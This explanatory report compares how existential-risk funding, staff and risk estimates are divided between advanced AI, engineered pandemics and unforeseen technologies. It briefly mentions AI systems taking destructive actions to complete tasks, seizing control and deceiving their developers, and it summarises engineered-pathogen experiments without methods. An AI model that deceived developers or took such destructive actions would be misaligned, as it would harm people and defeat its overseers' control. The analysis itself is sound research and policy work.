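# How to divide effort between existential risks from AI, engineered pandemics and unidentified technologies

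## What is being divided, and between which risks?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early, or will survive with its prospects permanently and drastically reduced. Reducing such risks is the main aim of a small community of researchers, policy staff and funders. They have to decide how to divide their effort between advanced artificial intelligence, pandemics caused by engineered organisms, and dangerous technologies that nobody has yet identified. Work on one of these uses people and money that could have gone to another. Even an organisation that never discusses how to divide its effort does so through its hiring.

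### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), gives examples that don't involve extinction, such as a pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. American law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines existential risk more narrowly, as only the potential for human extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship would not qualify.

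A global catastrophe is an event that kills or harms people on a worldwide scale, but writers disagree about how large it has to be. In their 2008 book, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković spoke of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009). The Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group, set the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population or something comparable, Gizmodo reported. With about eight billion people alive, a tenth is about 800 million deaths, eighty times the figure in the 2008 book.

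Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why extinction differs from other catastrophes. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only killing everyone prevents all later generations from existing. He believed most people would say the opposite.

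An invented case shows how this affects priorities. A vaccine programme lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by one percentage point. A containment programme costs the same and lowers the chance of extinction by a twentieth of a percentage point. Counting only people now alive, the vaccine programme saves eight million lives in expectation and the containment programme saves four million. If future people count too, containment is far better. Bostrom's most cautious figure for the human lives that Earth alone could still hold is 10^16 (a billion people at a time, for a billion years), and a twentieth of a percentage point of that is five trillion lives. This comparison is a bit too simple, because a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity might set off a collapse from which nobody recovers. If one such pandemic in twenty did so, the two programmes would be about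 equally valuable.

Not everyone accepts that extinction would be so bad. Greaves notes that the claim is less secure on "person-affecting" views, which tie the value of an outcome to the people it affects, and on views that consider relieving suffering far more important than creating happiness. Some writers also think that other animals would be better off without humans. People who hold such views can still fear a permanent tyranny. They would presumably put more effort into preventing that and less into preventing extinction, and that alone would affect which hazards they prioritize.

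### The three claimants

Advanced AI could lead to an existential catastrophe in several ways. People could lose control of it. The Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) describes systems above human level that take destructive actions as a step towards completing a task. People could also misuse AI, for example to design a weapon. If that weapon is a pathogen, the risk belongs under both AI and engineered pandemics. Finally, a group or state with much better AI than everyone else could seize power, which would be existential if it lasted, even if few people died.

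An engineered pandemic is one caused by an organism that people have modified or built, whether it escapes by accident or someone releases it on purpose. Natural selection works against pathogens that are both very deadly and very contagious, because they destroy the hosts they need. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) argues that bioengineering could get round this limit, and cites experiments on lethality and on spread. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, normally harmless to mice, and accidentally produced a strain that killed 60% of them, including mice immune to the original. Other laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. These results are limited to mice and ferrets, and no single virus combined both properties, but they show that people can increase lethality and contagiousness beyond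 their natural levels.

Unidentified technological risks come from technologies that do not exist yet or whose danger nobody has recognised. Nuclear weapons are a precedent. Hiroshima was bombed only six years after Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt, and a list of technological dangers drawn up in 1930 would have had no reason to include fission. Bostrom compares the position to that of someone outside a dark cave, who would be foolish to call it safe just because they cannot tell whether a lion is inside. Nobody can hire a specialist in an unidentified risk, so effort can go only to searching for early signs (horizon scanning) and to preparations that would help against many threats.

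Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards get little of the community's effort because the long survival of humans and *Homo erectus* suggests that natural extinction risk is low. Beckstead and Ord start from the roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, that humans have existed. If natural hazards had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping humans out each century, the probability of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or about 1.8%. *Homo erectus* lasted some 18,000 centuries. At a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, the probability of that would be (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000. Beckstead and Ord put both results under 2%, but the *Homo erectus* figure is about 2.7%, which is still low enough to support the argument. Natural extinction risk is probably below these rates, and the risks from specific hazards look much smaller still.

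Humanity's survival record is subject to a selection effect, because nobody from an extinct species is around to report a bad one. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall that drew on work on this effect and still found a strong case that human-caused risk is larger than natural risk. The bound also covers only extinction. Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, and Beckstead and Ord thought in 2014 that natural pandemics were then a greater threat than engineered pathogens. No comparable survival record exists for new technologies.

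Effort could also go towards reducing the risks from nuclear war and climate change. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed both for the research organisation RAND, alongside AI and pandemics. Greaves counts both as possible causes of existential catastrophe, because nuclear war could lead to a collapse without recovery and extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support.

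### What is scarce, and whose effort it is

Money is the easiest resource to count, but it is not always what limits the work. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group at the centre of this field until 2024, began with three salaried researchers besides its director and reached about forty staff at its peak. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million. According to Sandberg, who worked there, much of that money stayed unspent because the philosophy faculty had little capacity to hire and then froze hiring.

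Policymakers' attention is the third scarce resource, after money and researchers' time, and it tends to follow events. Sandberg recalls that Covid-19 made global risks far more salient to officials. An official with an hour for extreme risks cannot hear a full case for each. The three resources therefore need not be divided in the same way. A funder could sensibly put most of its research money into AI while its policy staff spend most of their meetings on biology, if that is where ministers are ready to act.

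The right split also depends on whose effort is being divided. The world's effort includes that of health ministries, armies, vaccine makers and AI companies, nearly all of which act for their own reasons. The community controls only a small part of the total and has to choose in light of what the others already do. Suppose the world should ideally spend equal sums on AI safety and engineered pandemics, and others already spend 90 on pandemics and 10 on AI. A community with 20 to spend should then give all of it to AI safety. But if most of the 90 goes to seasonal flu and hospital beds, it may do little against an engineered organism, and the community might do better to fund work on engineered pandemics instead.

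The relevant measure for the community is the marginal return, or how much the next unit of money or work reduces risk. Sandberg says the institute reasoned this way from early on, looking for topics that others neglected, developing them, and handing them on once they could continue without its support.

### Where the question came from

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, and for its first few years it worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Catastrophic risk became a separate field around 2008, with Bostrom and Ćirković's book and a conference in Oxford. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started at Cambridge in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, until then the Future of Humanity Institute's administrator, became its founding executive director.

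Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom, Beckstead, Ord and three colleagues wrote *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, the brief of September 2014. They addressed it to governments and picked out four technologies:

- Synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, could let a small group make a pathogen worse than smallpox.
- Geoengineering, such as pumping sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere to cool the planet, could let one country alter everyone's climate, with drought or ozone loss among the possible side effects.
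- Distributed manufacturing, from 3D printers to hypothetical home machines that build with atomic precision, could take weapons production out of reach of arms control.
- Artificial general intelligence, a system able to think and plan across all the domains that humans can, could cause accidents or hand its owner a decisive advantage over all rivals.

Nuclear weapons need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, rare materials that governments can guard. The brief raised the concern that these newer technologies have no such bottleneck.

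The Future of Humanity Institute brief gives economic reasons why markets and governments would not deal with these risks unprompted. Protection against a global catastrophe is a global public good because everyone benefits, so even a large country that pays for it captures only a small part of the value. Public attention usually follows a disaster, and this one has not happened yet. The costs of regulation fall on a few regulators and firms, who lobby, while the benefits are spread thinly over people who hardly notice them. Many of the beneficiaries are not yet born and cannot vote, and politicians face elections every few years.

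The brief also estimates the expected loss in dollars. If world output stays at $70 trillion a year, then at a 3% discount rate all future economic activity is worth a little over $2,000 trillion today. Participants at the 2008 conference had put the chance of a technological catastrophe this century at 10%. If that risk is spread evenly over the century and such an event would destroy a tenth of the value of future economic activity, the expected loss is at least $200 billion a year. This estimate relies on an informal survey and covers technological catastrophes as a whole, so it doesn't show how to divide the $200 billion between pathogens and AI.

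The first proposals are meant to improve understanding of the risks by paying scientists to report on dangers in their own fields, adding unprecedented risks to horizon scans and national risk registers, and commissioning an independent review like the Stern Review on climate change. The next would make institutions safer through an anonymous contact point for worried scientists and compulsory insurance for dangerous research. The longer-term proposals are more concrete and include screening of DNA orders, broad-spectrum vaccines and safe virtual environments for testing AI.

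The brief recommended treating the whole class of risks together, because governments can assess them in similar ways and the prudent responses are often alike. In 2014, many of the dangers were also too unknown or too distant for anyone to be confident in a measure against one specific outcome. This is a serious argument against dividing effort by hazard at all. It fits the early proposals well, since a risk register or a reporting line serves any technology. It fits the nine longer-term measures less well, because three deal only with biology and one only with AI, while none is specific to geoengineering or distributed manufacturing. The argument relies on ignorance of the hazards, so it weakens for any hazard that people come to understand well enough to name a remedy.

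Beckstead and Ord made a similar case that year in a chapter for the annual report of the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser. Their chapter covers a shorter list of technologies, with sections on engineered pathogens and AI but nothing on distributed manufacturing. It discusses geoengineering mainly in a boxed case study by Huw Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who point out that the world can decline to use geoengineering, whereas commercial incentives push other risky technologies forward whatever anyone decides.

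Beckstead and Ord's chapter is cautious about AI. It cites a 2012 survey of leading AI researchers, whose median answer gave an 8% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, but also a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that doubted such outcomes. Beckstead and Ord had limited confidence in either. Only 29 of 100 researchers had answered the survey, and people who are skilled at building AI are not necessarily skilled at forecasting its effects. The panel had given no reasons for its doubts and had invited none of the people who were worried. Beckstead and Ord concluded that nobody could rule the risk out and that governments should investigate it. This justifies some effort on AI, but it does not show that AI deserves more than biology, and they did not claim that it did.

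The Oxford institute had turned to AI earlier, and according to Sandberg this owed a good deal to a book. Bostrom started writing about existential risk in general in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Funding rose after the book came out, and in 2017 Allan Dafoe set up a programme on the governance of AI that grew into the largest team. Another team worked on biology. It studied how to trace engineered organisms to the laboratories that made them, attended meetings on the Biological Weapons Convention, and turned to Covid-19 in 2020. The Cambridge institute was also interested in biology, and staff of both institutes attended a biosecurity workshop at the German Foreign Ministry in Berlin in September 2014. Sandberg warns that he writes as an insider and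 is not unbiased. Judging by his history, curiosity, talent and available grants seem to have shaped the division of effort at least as much as any calculation did.

The governance team left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its former staff and ideas are now spread across several newer organisations, each with its own funders and priorities.

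## How are money and people divided now?

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on existential risk, committed more than five times as much money to AI as to biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent and contain dangerous outbreaks. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

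### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity programmes are both growing fast, but the split of money between them has barely changed. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports AI commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. Biosecurity got $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. AI's share of the combined sum was 85% in 2024 and 84% in 2025. The 2026 figures aren't directly comparable, because the AI figure is a full-year forecast and the biosecurity figure is a running total. If biosecurity keeps up its pace, it will reach about $225 million for the year, and AI's share will be about 82%.

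AI funding comes in large grants. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), which is about as much as biosecurity had received in total so far that year. Commitments also exceed current spending, because some grants cover several years. More than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is meant to last two years, and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI is meant to last three.

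The amount spent on AI safety depends on which grants are counted. The $351 million covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", but it isn't clear whether it includes grants for AI policy. The technical safety team alone gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The whole organisation gave over $1 billion that year across causes including global health and farm animals, so AI received about a third of the total and biosecurity about 6%.

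According to the same letter, the organisation has tried to equalise marginal returns, moving money between areas until an extra dollar did about as much good in each. If this had worked perfectly, the last dollar for AI and the last dollar for biosecurity would be equally useful despite the five-to-one split. But the chief executive wrote that with nearly every budget rising, staff should now think less about marginal trade-offs and more about ambitious projects. Staff time is also the main constraint on the AI and biosecurity programmes, so the split probably reflects where a limited number of grantmakers could find and set up good projects, as well as a judgement about the risks.

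### Other funders

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven funders with their giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. The amounts add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017.

Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, is second, with $60 million in 2025 and an expected $350 million in 2026. The Swiss non-profit Macroscopic expects to go from $30 million in 2025 to $100 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, gave $35 million in 2025 and expects to give about $30 million in 2026.

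These totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another. Longview's 2026 figure comes from doubling the growth its website showed between the end of 2025 and June. The bulletin doesn't cover biosecurity, so we can't tell from it whether the smaller funders favour AI over biosecurity as heavily as Coefficient Giving does.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds 26% of OpenAI, could eventually outspend all of them. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued this stake at around $130 billion in March 2026, though the foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024. The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) at least $1 billion over the following year, as part of a much longer effort that includes $25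 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience".

Neither sum should be counted as money for existential risk. The $1 billion also has to pay for medical research, work on jobs and community programmes. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, which may well help patients but have little to do with catastrophes. The resilience programme is the relevant part. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, its head, Zaremba, put its grants at more than $130 million, though the foundation had not yet finalised them. They cover engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, but he didn't say how much would go to each. The bulletin's estimate of $250 million for the foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 starts from the same $130 million, so it may include a good deal of money for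 biology.

People who have grown rich from AI companies, including staff who own shares, may become another large source of funding. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving expected the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy. Later that year it was preparing for one, but it named no sum and admitted that nobody knew how much would come or when. If these donors give mostly to the problem they know from work, AI's share of funding will rise further.

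### Governments and companies

How neglected each area is depends largely on what others spend. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that philanthropic money for pandemic prevention is roughly $1 billion. He thinks total spending aimed at worst-case pandemics, from all sources, is probably under $10 billion. By comparison, climate change attracts $6–10 billion a year from philanthropists and about $1.6 trillion in all.

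The clearest public figure for AI is much smaller. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a research fund, the Alignment Project, which stood at more than £27 million in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Part of that money came from OpenAI. A single fund is only part of a government's AI safety budget, so comparing £27 million with $10 billion would exaggerate the gap.

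AI companies are even harder to classify. Todd says they invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in making AI more powerful. Zaremba writes that they also put "substantial resources" into the safety of their models, but gives no amount. An informal count from September 2025 found about 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. A cost of $2 million a year for each is plausible, since Coefficient Giving loses recruits to company jobs paying millions. At that rate, payroll would be $180 million a year before computing costs, about half of Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2025.

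Whether an AI company's safety spending should count as spending on existential risk depends partly on what the staff do. Stopping a chatbot from insulting customers improves the product, and the company would pay for that anyway. Research on whether future systems could deceive their developers is much like the work that philanthropic grants fund. Outsiders usually can't tell how a company divides its safety budget between these two kinds of work.

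### How many people work on each

Todd estimates that around 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control. He thinks only tens of people focus directly on preventing someone from using AI to concentrate power. An informal count from September 2025, which also included governance and advocacy, came to about 1,100 full-time posts at some 115 organisations. Roughly 600 of the posts were technical and 500 were non-technical. Its compiler estimated about 400 for 2022.

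The count has errors in both directions. It lists 10 technical staff at one university group, which said it had about 18. It lists 25 people at a broader research centre, but a member of that centre thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks from advanced AI. The count also omits many academics who do relevant research but don't call it AI safety.

Money for AI safety has been growing faster than staff. Technical posts grew on a trend of about 21% a year over 2010–2025, while Coefficient Giving's AI commitments more than doubled in 2025 alone. Some of the difference goes on computing power and higher salaries, which Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to budget for. It may also mean that people are now scarcer than money in AI safety. No comparable headcount for biosecurity has turned up, so it is unclear whether people are divided between the two fields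 in the same proportion as money.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours, which steers many newcomers towards particular problems, decided in March 2025 to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to research careers in other areas. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives several reasons for the change. Staff thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them had expected five years earlier. They saw a chance to influence the outcome before laws and norms were settled. Not much work had gone into reducing the risks, and the organisation lacked the capacity to cover AI well while also covering everything else.

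80,000 Hours said in the announcement that it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and it accepted that those areas would become more neglected. It would still cover biosecurity where advanced AI affects it, and it suggested that someone else set up a careers service for the rest of biosecurity and for nuclear security. It called the new strategy a bet that might fail. One reader objected that if AI became impressive but levelled off before it was transformative, 80,000 Hours could lose credibility for years.

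Three months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added the use of AI to seize power near the top of the list. It also removed three broad approaches, including research into which global problems matter most, because comparing approaches with problems caused confusion. The organisation still valued that research but no longer ranked it beside AI and pandemics.

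80,000 Hours now lists loss of control over AI first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third, though Todd describes its top three problems as "nearly tied". This can be consistent with a funder giving AI five times as much money, because the ranking concerns how much good one more person could do, and an extra person might do nearly as much good in a small field as in a large one. The ranking is one organisation's judgement, and a poll of the community might rank the problems differently.

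### Who looks for other dangers

Some organisations work on a wider range of technologies. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, lists advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) and deliberate interventions in the climate in *Our focus areas*. It chose them because they are developing fast, could affect the whole world and lack clear rules. Its Incubator programme explores emerging topics that fall between established fields, ideally long before they become emergencies. The Incubator is the closest of these programmes to a search for unidentified risks, but the centre's description of it includes no budget.

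80,000 Hours also keeps a list of emerging priorities, which includes the moral status of digital minds, the gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over more of the economy, and the governance of space. Nearly everything on the list apart from space follows from advanced AI, so much of this search for new priorities happens within the field that already receives the most money.

We found no figure for total spending on horizon scanning and no count of the people who do it. Spending is certainly above zero, since the Incubator exists and other researchers scan for new risks as part of broader jobs.

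### The figures side by side

| Area | Year | Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving | One funder's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| AI | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving | The same, forecast for the full year |
| AI | 2025 | About $550 million | *AI safety funder bulletin*, rows added up | Eleven funders, with guesses and some double counting |
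| AI | 2026 | About $1.8 billion | *AI safety funder bulletin*, rows added up | The same funders' expected giving |
| AI | About 2025 | About 1,000 people | Todd | Researchers on alignment and control |
| AI, government | 2026 | Over £27 million | Business Today | One UK research fund, including company money |
| AI and biology | 2026 | Over $130 million | Zaremba | OpenAI Foundation resilience grants awaiting completion, including cybersecurity and young people |
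| Biosecurity | 2025 | $65 million | Coefficient Giving | One funder's commitments |
| Biosecurity | 2026 | Over $150 million | Coefficient Giving | The same, for roughly eight months |
| Pandemics | About 2025 | $1 billion | Todd | Philanthropy for pandemic prevention |
| Pandemics | About 2025 | Probably under $10 billion | Todd | All spending aimed at worst-case pandemics |
| Biosecurity staff | – | None found | – | – |
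| Horizon scanning, money and staff | – | None found | – | – |

Grant labels don't cleanly separate spending on AI from spending on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page showed a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield that was labeled AI, though it funded advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. Open Philanthropy also filed $2.34 million for AI fellowships under general capacity building. That category made up 15.7% of its grants in 2024, compared with 18.4% for AI and 4.0% for biosecurity. Counting half of capacity building as AI would raise the ratio of AI to biosecurity from about 4.6 to 6.6.

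What counts as pandemic spending matters even more. Todd's $1 billion from philanthropists is nearly twice the bulletin's total for AI safety in 2025, but it covers pandemic prevention in general, and much of it may do little against engineered organisms. The total of under $10 billion has the same problem. If 5% of $10 billion is relevant to engineered threats, that is $500 million, close to what the eleven funders gave to AI safety in 2025. If half is relevant, that is $5 billion, and engineered pandemics are much less neglected than the community's own budgets suggest.

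## How large is each risk, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic. One of his critics estimated the same two risks to be hundreds and thousands of times lower. Nobody can directly test who is right, so the reasoning behind each set of estimates matters a good deal.

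### The main estimates

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports older estimates from participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. They gave their best guesses at the chance, by 2100, that each of several hazards would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. The median estimates for extinction were 5% for superintelligent AI, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 19% for all causes together. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom, also got 5%. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results sceptically. For instance, they left out blank answers, so the medians are too high if some people left a blank to mean zero.

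Ord's list is longer. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) sets out, *The Precipice* gives 1 in 30 to human-caused risks that nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 to a group of "other" human-caused risks that includes nanotechnology and dystopias. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage get 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics get 1 in 10,000. If the risks on his list are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999, or about 82%. The remaining risk of about 18% is close to Ord's total of 1 in 6.

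A much larger survey covers AI alone. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. *Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports these results in a review of the field.

| Source | Who judged | Outcome | Period | AI | Engineered pandemics | Unforeseen risks | All risks |
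|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Conference participants, 2008 (medians) | At least 1 million dead | To 2100 | 10% | 30% | – | – |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | The same | At least 1 billion dead | To 2100 | 5% | 10% | – | – |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | The same | Extinction | To 2100 | 5% | 2% | – | 19% |
| *The Precipice* | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 17% |
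| Grace and colleagues, in Ó hÉigeartaigh | 2,778 AI authors, published 2024 | Extinction or equally bad | – | 38–51% of authors gave at least 10% | – | – | – |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Ord's figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, whereas the 2008 survey counted only deaths. An AI that ruled over a living but powerless humanity would count towards Ord's figure but not the survey's, which may explain part of the gap between 10% and 5%. The last row gives a share of respondents, not a probability. All of these judgements predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

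It isn't clear what Ord's 1 in 10 covers. He calls the risk "unaligned artificial intelligence" and writes mostly about a system that seizes control, but elsewhere in the chapter he mentions deliberate misuse of AI and people gradually handing it more power. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that he never says whether the 1 in 10 includes these scenarios. If it doesn't, his total for AI should be higher.

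Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could reverse his ranking. If he has overstated the risk from AI threefold and understated the risk from engineered pandemics threefold, the true figures are about 3% and 10%. His figures also allow for people taking the risks more seriously than they do now, so they would be too low for a hazard that everyone stopped working on.

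### What Ord thought had changed by 2024

Ord gave no new numbers in his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had changed by that much. In his view, the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. A lot had changed with pandemics and AI, but it was unclear whether the risk from either had gone up or down.

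The climate estimate fell for two reasons. Countries were no longer heading for the worst emissions path, so people had made the world safer. Climate scientists had also narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which only showed that the danger had been smaller all along. Because an estimate can fall without anyone having reduced the risk, falling estimates are poor evidence that a programme is effective.

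On pandemics, Ord was disappointed by health agencies during Covid-19 and by how little Britain and America spent afterwards on preparing for the next outbreak. Scientists also kept making pathogens more dangerous to study them. But several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year, although most experts had expected them to take at least two. He was excited about sequencing methods that can detect an unknown pathogen and about cleaner indoor air. He also expected AI to make dangerous biology accessible to more people.

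His view on AI changed more because of the kind of systems being built. While he was writing the book, the leading candidates for general intelligence were game-playing programs that were trained to win and had no information about human values. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains plenty of information about ethics. The remaining difficulty is getting them to act on it. They are also not agents by nature, but Ord expected that people would be able to build powerful agents from them, and companies since have. He considered the race between the largest technology companies bad news and the new interest from governments good news.

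### Pandemics lead until the question is extinction

In the 2008 survey, participants thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, and twice as likely to kill a billion. But they gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction, compared with 2% for an engineered pandemic. A billion people was about 15% of humanity in 2008 and is about 12% today, which is close to the 10% threshold that some writers use for a global catastrophe.

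Dividing the participants' median estimate for extinction by their median for a billion deaths is crude, but it suggests how likely they thought a catastrophe that killed a billion people was to kill everyone. The result is about one in five for engineered pandemics and one in a hundred for natural ones. For AI, the two medians are the same. The participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, while a disease would usually leave survivors.

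On these figures, a funder who most wants to avoid the death of a tenth of humanity would give pandemics more weight than AI, and one who cares mainly about extinction would give AI more weight. The case for prioritising pandemics at the lower threshold is stronger if natural ones count too, because participants gave natural pandemics a 5% chance of killing a billion people, and cleaner air or faster vaccines would help against both natural and engineered ones. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum 2020) makes the general point that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe it has to be to count. Many disagreements about whether AI or biology is riskier may just be about this threshold.

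### Where the numbers come from

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It graded each estimation method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its usefulness for decisions, and how easily a small research group could use it. Every method scored low on at least one of these.

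The simplest method is to count past events and calculate a rate. It suits asteroids and volcanoes, which leave traces for millions of years, but estimates from short records can be badly wrong. Suppose an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. The chance of seeing no impact in a century of records is 0.996^100, or about 67%, so most observers would conclude that the risk is lower than it is. Counting near misses helps correct this.

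When an event has never happened, researchers sometimes estimate its chance by extrapolating from smaller events. For example, they might assume that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, in which very large attacks are rare but not vanishingly so, and use that pattern to estimate the chance of an enormous one. Or they split the event into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. To estimate the risk that flu research would start a pandemic, two groups multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker gets infected by the chance that the infection then escapes control. Beard and colleagues found that the groups' answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, although both had used the same simple model. The data on laboratory accidents did very little to resolve the disagreement, because each group interpreted them differently.

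More elaborate models are better in theory but hard to apply to existential risk. Researchers can adapt existing models of flu or the climate, a method Beard and colleagues rate highly for rigour, but few groups studying existential risk have the skills to do this, and the people who built those models usually weren't trying to describe the worst cases. Another option is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each link has a probability that new evidence can update. Nobody had applied one directly to existential risk when Beard and colleagues wrote, and with so little evidence the results would depend heavily on the modeller's starting probabilities.

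The remaining option is to ask people for their estimates. About 45% of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model or data. People who give such estimates are often overconfident and find it hard to revise a number they have given publicly. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but hardly any of those who had published estimates mentioned having done it.

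Individual errors in a survey can cancel out if the respondents judge independently, but people who fill in a form at the same conference, as in 2008, probably don't. Multiplying medians can also give a misleading overall risk. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 90%, 10% and 50%. Both medians are 50%, which multiply to an overall risk of 25%. But the experts' own overall risks are 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%.

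Beard and colleagues want more use of structured methods, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. They describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. The specialists at first doubted that this could happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. Afterwards only one still called it impossible, and that specialist assumed that public health measures would always work. But discussion can also make a group's views more extreme, or push people to agree for the sake of agreeing. Beard and colleagues think AI in particular needs structured methods, because so many estimates of its risk come from unstructured surveys.

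In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, questions about extinction went both to specialists in each hazard and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The specialists were more worried about both AI and pathogens. They know their subject better, but some of them presumably chose it because they were already afraid of it. Superforecasters have the better record, but Beard and colleagues note that their accuracy falls considerably on questions more than a year ahead, so that record is weak support for a forecast about 2100. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, give people little reason to bet on extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

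Tonn and Stiefel (2013) concluded that no existing estimate of extinction risk came from a rigorous method. Beard and colleagues (2020) still found researchers repeating poor estimates when better ones existed.

### The case that Ord's figures are far too high

A critic of Ord's book, writing soon after it came out, put the risk from AI at 1 in 2,000 and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 500,000. The critic listed everything that would have to happen for each catastrophe to occur, estimated the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplied these probabilities.

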